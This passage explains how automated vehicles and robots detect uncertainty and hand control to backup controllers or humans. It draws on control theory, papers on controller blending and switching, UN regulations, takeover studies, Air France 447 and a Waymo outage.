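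The fatal crash among the nine happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA in June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla did not expect it to have made a difference in the other six. NHTSA adds that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting, so there may have been more than nine such crashes.

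On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. It now covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to the news site Electrek, cited in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

In its letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks for separate figures for the detection delay, the alert delay and the time the system takes to decide whether to stay engaged. It requests these figures for each condition and severity that leads to a handover. From a single total, a reader could not tell whether a late alert came from slow recognition or a slow decision.

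NHTSA also asks about the trade-off between misses and false alarms. It requests the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms for two versions of the monitor, the thresholds they use, and how many of their training examples contain fog, glare or dust. It also asks which updates since April 2023 were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether they changed the rate of misses. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla studied the effect on drivers.

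In the letter, NHTSA also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not reveal the document's contents. NHTSA also asks Tesla whether certain public statements are accurate, including a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

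None of this is a finding against Tesla. In March, NHTSA wrote that the incidents "raise concerns", and in July it still referred to an "alleged defect". Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer, unless NHTSA granted an extension. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential, so the measured delays may not become public even if Tesla has supplied them.

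## What can the machine do by itself when it is unsure?

When the car's fog monitor gives an alarm, the learned controller could keep driving but more cautiously. It could gather information, for instance by moving the car out from behind a lorry that blocks its view. The software could blend the learned controller's commands with those of a conventional controller, or switch completely to a backup controller. It could also bring the car to a stable stopped state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition.

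### Caution and probing

Control engineers have long studied caution and information-gathering together under the name dual control, the control of a system while still learning how it behaves. In *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning*, Schneider describes three components of a dual controller's decisions. The deterministic component assumes the current model is correct. The cautionary component allows for uncertainty in the model. The probing component leads the controller to take a worse or riskier action now to gather data that will improve later actions.

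Suppose the car is 1 metre from the centre of its lane. A steering correction of u metres moves it b × u metres towards the centre, where b depends on the tyres and the road. The best estimate of b is 1, with a variance of 0.25. The expected squared distance from the centre after the correction is

(1 − u)² + 0.25 × u²

A controller that treats the estimate as exact corrects by the full metre, for an expected error of 0.25. The best correction is 0.8 metres, which lowers the expected error to 0.20. The smaller correction is better because larger corrections make the outcome more uncertain. In the linear-quadratic-Gaussian problem described earlier, uncertainty did not change the best action because every action left the same amount of uncertainty.

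If the car is already in the centre, a cautious controller does nothing, so it learns nothing about b. A deliberate nudge of 0.2 metres adds an expected squared error of 0.05. With a position sensor whose noise variance is 0.01, observing the result halves the variance of b to 0.125. The next time the car is 1 metre off centre, the best correction leaves an expected squared error of 0.11 instead of 0.20. The nudge is worthwhile if the car is likely to need a large correction soon. But some probes are too dangerous. With a lorry close behind, for example, the car shouldn't test the road's grip by braking until the tyres slip.

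Schneider omits the probing term for much the same reason and tests caution alone. In his simulation, a cart had to move quickly to a new position without dropping the pole balanced on it. A simple linear controller managed this from a distance of 10 units but crashed from further away. A planner that treated a model learned from 50 data points as exact managed 12 units. It failed beyond that because its planned path went far outside the data.

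The cautious planner used the same 50 points but averaged over the range of outcomes that the model gave for each action. It moved the cart 17 units, kept the pole within 0.13 radians (about 7 degrees) of upright, and overshot the goal instead of braking sharply. Each run supplied useful new data, although the planner did not choose its actions for that purpose, and the cost fell from 12,393 in the first trial to 6,270 in the third.

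This works only if the model's uncertainty grows where data is scarce. It did not grow for the five networks that agreed on the wrong gap in fog. The planner also treats the model's errors at successive steps as independent, although Schneider notes that they are highly correlated.

### Blending two controllers

A conventional controller is often slower or clumsier than a learned one but more predictable in unfamiliar situations. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, combine the two by giving more weight to whichever has the smaller variance:

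blended action = (learned action × conventional variance + conventional action × learned variance) / (sum of the variances)

The machine can average the braking proposed by a learned policy and a conventional controller, weighting each proposal by the inverse of its variance, as a Kalman filter does with a prediction and a reading. Suppose the policy proposes braking at 1 metre per second squared and the controller proposes 5, and the controller's variance is 1. If the policy's variance is 0.25, the car brakes at 1.8. If the policy's variance rises to 4 in an unfamiliar situation, the car brakes at 4.2.

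The policy's variance comes from an ensemble of ten networks. The conventional controller always gives the same action for the same input, so Rana and colleagues add simulated sensor noise to its input many times and measure how much its action varies. They also set a minimum for this variance, because the conventional controller would otherwise dominate every decision. In practice the measured variance was usually below the minimum, so they were largely choosing the conventional controller's weight by hand.

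Rana and colleagues trained policies in simulation and ran them on real robots without further training. A wheeled robot with a laser scanner drove two routes through a cluttered office, and an arm moved its gripper to various goals.

| Controller | Office route 1 | Office route 2 | Arm: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 274 s | 277 s | 98.2% |
| Learned policy alone | Collision | Collision | 78.6% |
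| Blend | 135 s | 117 s | 98.2% |

The blend was also faster than a tuned version of a widely used navigation program, which took 263 and 258 seconds. On the arm, it was as reliable as the conventional controller and kept the joints in positions from which the arm could move about a third more freely, as measured by a standard index. Two office routes are a small test, but they show the benefit clearly, since the policy that crashed on its own halved the travel time as part of the blend.

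Averaging can be dangerous when both controllers are confident and disagree. If one steers left around a stationary lorry and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. Rana and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a representation that keeps the two options separate. The problem is harder to detect because the blend's variance depends only on the two input variances. Two controllers with a variance of 1 each give a blend with a variance of 0.5, whether their proposals are identical or opposite.

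### Switching while the backup can still recover

The Simplex architecture avoids averaging by letting only one controller act at a time. A complex controller handles normal operation, a simpler and more trustworthy one serves as backup, and a decision module switches between them. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) cites work from 1998 and 2001 as the origin of the idea. The complex controller can be an unverified neural network because the safety argument doesn't depend on it.

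The argument depends on the recoverable states, from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. The learned controller may act only while the machine will stay within these states until the next check, whatever the controller does. By the time the learned controller has visibly failed, the backup may no longer be able to help.

For the car, let the backup be a plain braking routine. To be conservative, the engineers assume that it slows the car by 5 metres per second every second, not the 6 in the earlier examples. From 25 metres per second, braking then takes

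25² / (2 × 5) = 62.5 metres

The half-second delay adds 12.5 metres, and an error of up to 10 metres in the measured gap adds another 10. The backup must therefore take over before the measured gap to a stationary vehicle falls below 85 metres. Above that distance, the learned controller can take any action that doesn't speed up the car, provided that the half second includes the time between checks.

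In the fog, the camera detects vehicles only at 50 metres. If the car is still travelling at 25 metres per second when it detects a lorry there, the backup brakes correctly and hits the lorry at about 16 metres per second. The car had left the recoverable states before there was anything to detect. To prevent this, the decision module has to treat the road beyond the visible range as if a stationary vehicle were standing just out of sight. The highest safe speed v then satisfies

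0.5v + v² / 10 + 10 = 50

which gives about 17.7 metres per second, or 64 kilometres an hour. With a visible range of 30 metres, the limit is about 12 metres per second.

Slowing from 25 to 17.7 metres per second takes about 44 metres, including the delay. If the fog begins abruptly, the car has to start slowing that far before it enters. A decision module that monitors only the gap to detected vehicles would leave the learned controller active all the way into the fog bank, because the gap would stay at or above 85 metres until a lorry appeared 50 metres ahead.

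### A margin that tightens gradually

The 85-metre rule permits everything until the last moment and then demands full braking. A control barrier function turns the same margin into a limit that tightens gradually. Engineers choose a quantity M that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the boundary. For a stationary vehicle ahead, leaving out the delay and the range error, they could use

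M = gap − speed² / 10

They then require that M never shrinks faster than a fixed multiple of its own size:

rate of change of M ≥ −α × M

When M reaches zero, it can shrink no further, so a car that starts on the safe side stays there. If the car brakes at a metres per second squared, M changes at a rate of speed × (a/5 − 1), and the requirement becomes

a ≥ 5 × (1 − α × M / speed)

A safety filter applies this limit to the learned controller's commands. If the controller already brakes hard enough, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise, it raises the braking to the minimum. When a machine has several controls, the filter typically selects the permitted action closest to the controller's command.

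The standard form needs the exact state, as Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, point out. A measurement-robust form demands an action that would be safe in every state consistent with the measurement. If the car knows its speed exactly but its measured gap may be 10 metres too long, the filter can simply subtract 10 from M. With α = 0.5 per second and a speed of 25 metres per second, the minimum braking is as follows:

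| Measured gap | If the gap is exact | If the gap may be 10 m too long |
|---|---|---|
| 112.5 m | 0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² |
| 87.5 m | 2.5 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| 72.5 m | 4.0 m/s² | 5.0 m/s² |
| 62.5 m | 5.0 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

In the last column, full braking begins at 72.5 metres. Adding the 12.5 metres for the delay gives the 85 metres of the switching rule. A filter has to act early for the same reason a switch does: at 62.5 metres it requires more braking than the engineers can count on, so no action is certain to be safe.

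The formula for M was easy to find here because the backup brakes in a straight line. For more complicated machines, *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) constructs the safe region from the states in which a backup controller can keep the machine safe, and adds the allowance for measurement error. The paper reports tests in simulation and on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera.

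The allowance normally requires a limit on the measurement error, which is hard to state for a neural network in unfamiliar weather. Nanayakkara and colleagues derive a robust form that engineers can design without knowing the size of the uncertainty, but it cannot make an inaccurate sensor adequate. A car that overestimates the gap by 50 metres can still brake too late under any rule based on the gap.

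### When switching is worth the cost

The Simplex rule covers the worst case, and in many situations it would keep the backup in control most of the time. Engineers may instead weigh the inconvenience of the backup against the risk of continuing. Suppose that using the backup costs c, a failure costs L, and the learned controller will fail with probability p if it continues. Continuing then has an expected cost of p × L, so the machine should switch when

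p > c / L

With the earlier penalties of 5 for slowing down and 1,000 for a collision, the threshold for slowing down is 0.5 per cent. In the earlier example, the chance of an unseen vehicle exceeds this threshold in fog but not in clear air. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two penalties, which helps when nobody can agree on the cost of a collision in money.

The rule assumes that the estimate of p is accurate, and the two previous sections explained why it often isn't. The rule also assumes that p and c cover the same period. A failure probability of 0.1 per cent per second is below the threshold, but over ten seconds it adds up to about 1 per cent. The engineers should compare that total with the cost of using the backup for ten seconds.

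The rule also treats the decision as final. Waiting may be better than switching now if the next image will probably show whether there is a lorry ahead and the backup could still recover after that image. At the edge of the recoverable states, the machine can't wait because the backup could no longer recover after the delay.

The most doubtful assumption is that the backup never fails. If it fails with probability q, switching costs c + q × L, and the rule becomes

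p > q + c / L

With q at 0.5 per cent, the threshold doubles to 1 per cent. A car that stops in its lane in fog, for example, no longer risks driving into a lorry, but the next driver may run into it. If that is more likely than the collision the car was trying to avoid, the car should slow down and keep moving until it finds a safer place.

Lazarus and colleagues had a program learn when to switch a simulated six-rotor drone to a backup, which cut the motors and opened a parachute. The drone had to stay inside a box of airspace around its planned route. The penalty was 1 for leaving the box and a smaller amount, which the researchers varied, for opening the parachute, so the smaller penalty corresponds to c / L. Without the backup, the drone left the box in about a quarter of flights in random winds.

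The learned rule decided when to open the drone's parachute using a weighted sum, simple enough for engineers to check, of the drone's distance from the edge, its velocity and the wind. Velocity and wind matter because a drone heading towards the edge with the wind behind it is in more danger than one flying away. Across the settings tested, this rule gave a better balance between safety and unnecessary parachute openings than opening the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the edge.

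A parachute cannot be repacked in flight, so that switch works only once. A machine that can switch back needs separate thresholds for starting and ending the backup, like the two visibility thresholds described earlier. Without them, it may switch too often, which can destabilise the machine even when each controller is stable on its own.

If every switch costs an extra s, the car should switch to the backup when p exceeds (c + s) / L and switch back when p falls below (c − s) / L. With c = 5, s = 2 and L = 1,000, the two thresholds are 0.7 and 0.3 per cent. Between them, the car keeps its current controller. This simple rule compares costs one period at a time. If the benefit of switching lasts for many periods, the thresholds should be closer together.

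### Thresholds set from data

Many systems switch based on a measure of uncertainty that isn't a failure probability, so c / L can't serve as their threshold. *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) describes an early attempt to learn the threshold. A neural network learned to copy a conventional controller that plans ahead, and Monte Carlo dropout estimated the network's uncertainty. The conventional controller took over when that estimate exceeded the threshold.

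One program searched for the level of uncertainty at which a conventional controller should take over from the network. It drew candidate thresholds from a bell curve, tried each in simulation, kept the best, and fitted a new bell curve to those. Rewarding success alone would have driven the threshold to zero, because the conventional controller was better at the task. The program therefore gave 1 point for every step under the network's control, as well as T points for completing a task of T steps. The method found workable thresholds for balancing a pole on a cart whose mass suddenly changed, and for steering a small simulated car around an obstacle that was missing from the training images.

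These rewards make it worth tolerating a high risk of failure before switching. If the conventional controller always succeeds, switching with n steps left gives up n points to avoid a possible loss of T points. Under the c / L rule, switching is then worthwhile only when the failure probability exceeds n / T, which is 50 per cent halfway through the task. Lee and colleagues also report that in the driving simulator the uncertainty rose "far later than would be ideal". Changing the threshold cannot fully solve this, because lowering it enough to switch sooner would also cause more unnecessary switches.

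*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation Based on Reinforcement* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same idea to a simulated local electricity network, where a learned controller sets the output of generators and batteries. Several neural networks predict future costs, including penalties for overloaded lines and unsafe voltages, and the disagreement among them is used as the measure of uncertainty. When they disagree too much, a conventional optimisation program takes over and calculates the cheapest settings that satisfy the electricity network's physical limits at that moment.

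To set the threshold, Zhang collects situations in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference controller and measures the learned controller's uncertainty in each. For a tolerance of 10 per cent, Zhang sets the threshold so that the uncertainty exceeds it in 90 per cent of these situations. This method doesn't require a failure probability, but it requires examples of failure that resemble those the system will meet in use.

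| Tolerance | Test episodes that used the backup | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess constraint cost is the amount by which the learned controller's penalties exceeded the reference controller's. If the backup removed all of the excess whenever it acted, using it in a random 61.5 per cent of episodes would remove about 61.5 per cent of the excess on average. Choosing the episodes with the uncertainty measure does considerably better, but at either setting the backup still acts in most of the test episodes. Those episodes contained many deliberately unusual conditions, so the backup should act less often in ordinary operation.

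Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) return to the Simplex question of whether the backup can still recover in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*. Their robot is the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, and its backup is a learned balancing policy. No formula like the one for stopping distance exists for a falling humanoid, so they trained a network to predict whether the balancing policy could bring the robot to a steady upright stance within 3 seconds.

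A simulated robot that only walks rarely gets close to falling, so the training data at first lacked borderline cases. Feng and colleagues trained a second policy to push the robot into unfamiliar states while avoiding clearly unrecoverable ones, then ran the balancing policy from each new state and recorded the result. The monitor treats states with high uncertainty as unrecoverable. Over 30 rounds, the share of recoverable states that it identified in a difficult test rose from 67 to 89 per cent.

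The balancing policy takes over when the predicted recovery is too poor or the uncertainty is too high, and it stays in control until the robot is stationary. The table gives results from simulated walks, with 4,096 trials at each push strength. The "impaired" walking policy received very noisy readings and sometimes lost its sensors.

| Walking policy | Longest push | Falls without monitor | Falls with monitor | Trials in which the backup took over |
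|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Normal | 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Impaired | None | 35.0% | 10.6% | 93.3% |
| Impaired | 0.3 s | 47.8% | 20.8% | 94.8% |

The monitor raised no false alarms in undisturbed walking, whereas a comparison monitor trained with an earlier method raised alarms in more than 86 per cent of harmless states. When the robot walked with the impaired policy, the first monitor prevented more than half of the falls, but the robot rarely completed a walk without interruption.

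### The backup in the same fog

With the normal policy, the monitor predicted every fall, but the balancing policy could not prevent most of them. In the trials with the longest pushes, the balancing policy took over in 20.2 per cent of trials and 8.9 per cent still ended in a fall, so it failed in about 44 per cent of the trials in which it took over. Feng and colleagues attribute the remaining falls mainly to the large random variations in their simulator and expect fewer on a real robot, but they report no fall rate for their hardware tests. On average, the monitor confidently predicted failure 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground, which might leave the robot time to fall less harmfully.

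Other systems rely on an idealised backup. The parachute in Lazarus and colleagues' simulation slowed only the drone's vertical movement. A real one would also change how the drone drifts in the wind, and might carry it out of the box. Rana and colleagues used conventional controllers that they had already adjusted to behave safely. The braking routine in the car example depends on tyre grip, so on a wet road that allows a deceleration of only 3 metres per second squared, the 85-metre threshold should be about 127 metres.

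A backup also needs information, so the sensor problem that made the learned controller unreliable may affect the backup too. Lee and colleagues gave their conventional controller full knowledge of the state, while the learned controller had only a camera. This makes the switch look safer than it would be on a car where both depend on the same camera. Zhang's backup calculates its settings from the current readings, and the tests of the uncertainty measure include false readings injected by an attacker. If the backup receives the same false readings, it will calculate the best settings for those readings rather than for the actual state of the network. Rana and colleagues assume that sensor noise is small.

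Suppose the car has slowed to 17.7 metres per second in the fog, as the formula requires, but the fog makes it overestimate every gap by 20 metres instead of the assumed 10. The braking routine takes over when the measured gap reaches 50 metres. The true gap is 30 metres, the car needs 40 to stop, and it hits the lorry at about 10 metres per second. The routine and the switch both worked as designed, but the car crashed because the engineers had measured the 10-metre error limit in clear weather. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX was a real automatic protection that made matters worse by acting on a false reading.

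The safest backups need less information than the controllers they replace. To slow down when visibility drops, a car needs to know its speed and roughly how far it can see, but it doesn't need to identify or locate a lorry. Stopping on the hard shoulder requires much more information, including a view of the lane markings and any vehicle already parked there. A car with only a camera should therefore slow down while it can still see well enough to choose where to stop.

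## What happens when control passes to a person?

The car in the fog could signal its driver to take over instead of switching to an automatic backup. A person can understand a police officer's wave or an ambulance's siren without thousands of training examples. But the driver may be reading when the signal comes, and the fog may limit the driver's view as much as the camera's.

### Who has to respond

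The SAE levels introduced earlier differ mainly in what they leave to the person.

| Level | Who drives | Who responds when the system reaches its limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system assists, and the person supervises all the time | The person, with or without a warning |
| 3 | The system, inside its ODD | The person, after a request |
| 4 | The system, inside its ODD | The system, which stops safely by itself if necessary |

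At Level 2, the driver has to notice the system's mistakes even without an alert, as in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating. The driver remains responsible, according to the introduction to a UN regulation on driver assistance (UNECE, 2024). At Level 3, the driver may look away from the road but must be ready to resume driving.

### Ten seconds in the rules

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets detailed rules for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between opposing traffic. These systems may drive at up to 130 km/h, but may exceed 60 km/h only if they can change lanes by themselves while bringing the car to a safe stop.

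When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, which combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Any film or game on the car's built-in screens stops at once. Within 4 seconds, the warning has to intensify and include a vibration. Meanwhile, the system keeps driving and may slow down. The driver can take over by holding the steering wheel while looking at the road.

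If the driver does nothing, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, until the car stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. After a severe failure, the manoeuvre may begin immediately.

The system must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. Without them it gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who faints just after giving the required signs could therefore be unconscious for 55 seconds before the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre. At 25 metres per second, the car travels almost 1.4 kilometres in that time. The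 regulation can allow this delay because the system is still supposed to be driving safely.

### Asking before the limit

At 25 metres per second, a vehicle travels 250 metres in ten seconds, but the camera's range in the fog is only 50 metres, which the vehicle covers in 2 seconds. If the transition demand comes when a stationary lorry appears, even a driver who reacts instantly will hit it, because braking alone takes 52 metres.

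UNECE's regulation distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or bad weather. Before a planned event, the demand to take over has to come early enough for the car to stop in time if nobody responds. From 25 metres per second, the car travels about 328 metres during the ten-second wait and the gentle braking afterwards. For an unplanned event, the regulation requires a demand only "upon detection".

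It deals with the resulting danger by limiting the car's speed. Throughout the transition, the system must drive slowly enough to stop behind a stationary vehicle from the distance at which it can currently detect one. At 90 km/h, the example car needs a detection range of at least 75 metres, which is the backup's braking distance plus the distance covered during the half-second delay in the previous section. With a range of 50 metres, the limit is 70 km/h. The previous section's limit was 64 km/h because it allowed for an error in the measured gap.

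Under these rules, the system has to keep the vehicle safe for the whole handover without the driver's help. It can do so only if it detects that its range has shrunk.

A forecast would let the car issue a takeover demand sooner. Suppose the car's ODD requires 150 metres of visibility, and visibility falls by 5 metres every second as the car approaches the fog. If the car issues the demand at 150 metres, visibility will be only 100 metres when the ten seconds are over. To finish the handover inside the ODD, it has to issue the demand at 200 metres, or at about 231 metres to leave time for a complete stop as well.

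But visibility can fall to 231 metres and then recover. If only one such dip in four continues below 150 metres, three out of four takeover demands are false alarms. The forecast also fails if the fog begins abruptly. The car would then need a warning at least 328 metres before the edge of the fog, from a weather service or another vehicle already in it.

### The rules adopted in 2026

The ten-second rule predates the current version of the regulation and may soon matter less. In 2025, the UN's vehicle forum adopted a supplement that mainly changed the rules on lane changes and engine restarts, according to *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

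On 24 June 2026, the same forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted on identical rules under two international agreements. One agreement lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other, which has no mutual recognition.

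Reports differ on when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) gives about one month after adoption, while a UN official quoted by The Korea Herald expects January 2027. The later date seems more likely for the agreement with mutual recognition, because Regulation 157 took about seven months to take effect, from June 2020 to January 2021.

The new regulation, number 185, distinguishes systems that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle-security company, a system that needs such a person must verify that they are ready before it transfers control. If the person is absent or fails to respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for what this reference calls a minimal risk condition. Regulation 157 will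 remain, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a change that would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new regulation.

Regulation 157 contains many fixed numbers, such as the ten seconds and the detection ranges. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) explain that the new rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests and more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after the vehicles are on the road. This suits systems whose limits nobody can list completely, but it makes the result depend more on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence and the regulator's review.

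### Touching the wheel and regaining control

In takeover experiments, volunteers usually sit in a driving simulator while the car drives itself for a while, then receive a request to take control. The easiest result to measure is the takeover time, the time from the request to the driver's first action, such as gripping the wheel or pressing the brake.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They took longer when holding a device such as a phone. Conditions with a longer average time also had more variation between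 drivers, so a manufacturer cannot assume that adding a fixed allowance to the average will cover the slowest drivers.

Drivers may take much longer if nothing forces them to hurry. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take over when asked to do so without immediate danger. Some would have been too slow for the ten-second rule, though they might have been faster in an emergency.

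A hand on the wheel is also a poor sign that the driver is in control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after taking over, during which a car moving at 25 metres per second travels about a kilometre.

Drivers need time to understand the traffic too. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the other cars on a plan and judge their speeds. The placements stopped improving once clips reached about 7 to 12 seconds, but the speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had nothing to do during the clips but watch the screen, so a driver who also has to put down a phone and find the pedals may need longer.

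Drivers can take over faster but handle the situation worse. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning before they reached an obstacle. With 5 seconds, the drivers decided faster but generally responded less well. A designer who judged warnings by takeover time alone would prefer the 5-second warning.

A later meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) covers 51 experiments and examines both the speed and quality of takeovers. Takeovers were worse when drivers had been doing something else, especially something that used the same abilities as driving, such as looking at a screen. The evidence that short warnings reduce quality was weak. Giving drivers extra information during the takeover had no measurable effect in the forms researchers had tried, so a better display is not an obvious substitute for more time.

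The ten seconds in Regulation 157 give most drivers ample time to touch the controls, but may not be enough for them to steer steadily and know how fast the surrounding cars are moving. Most of these experiments also took place in simulators, soon after the volunteers had learned to expect a request. A driver who has commuted for a year without receiving a request may respond differently.

The regulation's check of whether the driver is looking at the road helps, but it cannot show whether the driver has understood what is there. In the fog, the car can help more by slowing down before it hands over control. At 15 metres per second, the car needs about 19 metres to brake to a stop, so a driver who can see 50 metres ahead has about 2 seconds to react.

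### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The account below follows the 2012 final report by the French accident investigation agency, the BEA. The crew had to take over from a conventional autopilot, but taking over from a learned controller would be just as difficult.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. It measured its airspeed using pitot probes, tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and ice crystals probably blocked them. The computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual automatic protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an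 angle.

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on false data. The comparison between sensors prevented that here, but it left the pilots with the same inconsistent airspeeds, no advance warning and less protection than before. The crew could see that the autopilot was off but had to work out why, and the BEA criticised the lack of a clear cockpit display of the inconsistency that the computers had identified.

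One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recognised the stall. The recording ends less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

A flaw in the stall warning may have made the diagnosis harder. The warning depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, whose readings the computers rejected when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots. In the deep stall, the measured airspeed fell below that limit and the warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the measured airspeed rose enough to restart the warning. A pilot who judged actions by the alarm could have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

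The unreliable data explain only the start of the accident. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most, so the crew had valid instruments for most of the descent but did not trust or understand them. The BEA lists inappropriate control inputs among the causes and notes that neither co-pilot had practised flying the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed.

The pilots also had a procedure that did not depend on the faulty sensors, but they did not apply it. They were supposed to set a certain nose angle and engine thrust, which together keep the speed within safe limits, and then look for the fault. Like slowing the car when visibility is limited, this procedure requires less information than normal operation. An autopilot could in principle hold such a setting for a while after it detects the sensor disagreement, to give the crew time to diagnose the problem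 before taking over.

### Robotaxis that ask for advice

Driverless taxis can contact a person elsewhere for help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes how this works at Waymo, which had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote operator. The operator advises the car on the safest action but does not steer or brake, and the car normally follows the advice.

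When a remote operator only answers a car's request for help, the car keeps control, so this is not a full handover. It avoids the danger of remote driving, where a delay in the video link would matter at every moment, and it lets one operator help many cars. But the car needs a safe place to wait for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's account of the day, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Sometimes a car sent a request for confirmation before crossing. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and the delayed responses contributed to congestion on already overloaded streets.

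Social media users posted videos of Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard of Waymos blocking some emergency vehicles, and that he had called the company's chief executive to ask for the cars to leave the roads. Waymo suspended its service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Axios also reports that tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars.

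The figure of 7,000 crossings does not give a failure rate, because Waymo's account leaves out how many confirmation requests there were, how many cars stopped and how long the delays lasted. Even if 99 per cent of the crossings had gone smoothly, the other 70 could have blocked 70 junctions at busy times.

Several outside experts initially told Axios that the outage might instead have interrupted the mobile network that links the cars to the operators. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith discussed this and two other possibilities, which he labelled as speculation. The cars may have rejected the operators' advice, or the company may have lacked a good way to sort and assign more requests than its staff could handle. Waymo's later explanation supports the idea of too many requests but does not rule out the other causes.

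Bryant Walker Smith, a law scholar who studies automated driving, also asks whether a car that behaves this way is Level 4. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help, he would call it Level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably more accurate, because the car depends on a person to get it out of that situation. He has argued for four years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard of safety. Without one, a manufacturer could count almost any stop as a success.

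### When every car asks at once

An invented fleet shows how quickly such a service can fail. Suppose that 800 cars each ask for help once an hour and that each request takes an operator one minute. The work amounts to

800 / 60 ≈ 13.3 operators

so a team of 20 has plenty of spare time. If the requests arrive independently, more than 20 arrive in only about 3 per cent of minutes, and the team soon catches up.

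Now a power failure makes each car ask every 15 minutes. The cars need

800 / 15 ≈ 53.3 operators

but there are still only 20. The queue does not grow forever, because a waiting car asks no further questions. The operators answer 20 requests a minute, so on average each of the 800 cars gets an answer every 40 minutes. Out of those 40 minutes, it drives for 14, waits for 25 and spends 1 with an operator. About 500 cars are then waiting at any moment. If the requests come at random times, about 250 cars are already waiting ten minutes after the outage begins.

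A company would not see this risk in its operators' average workload. Over an ordinary month, it would find them busy two-thirds of the time and might decide to reduce the team. The normal service was efficient because requests were independent, which they no longer are when a shared condition causes them. Fog, flooding or a large street festival could have the same effect as a power failure. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue more generally that safe operation depends more on coping when demand surges and disruptions coincide than on average performance.

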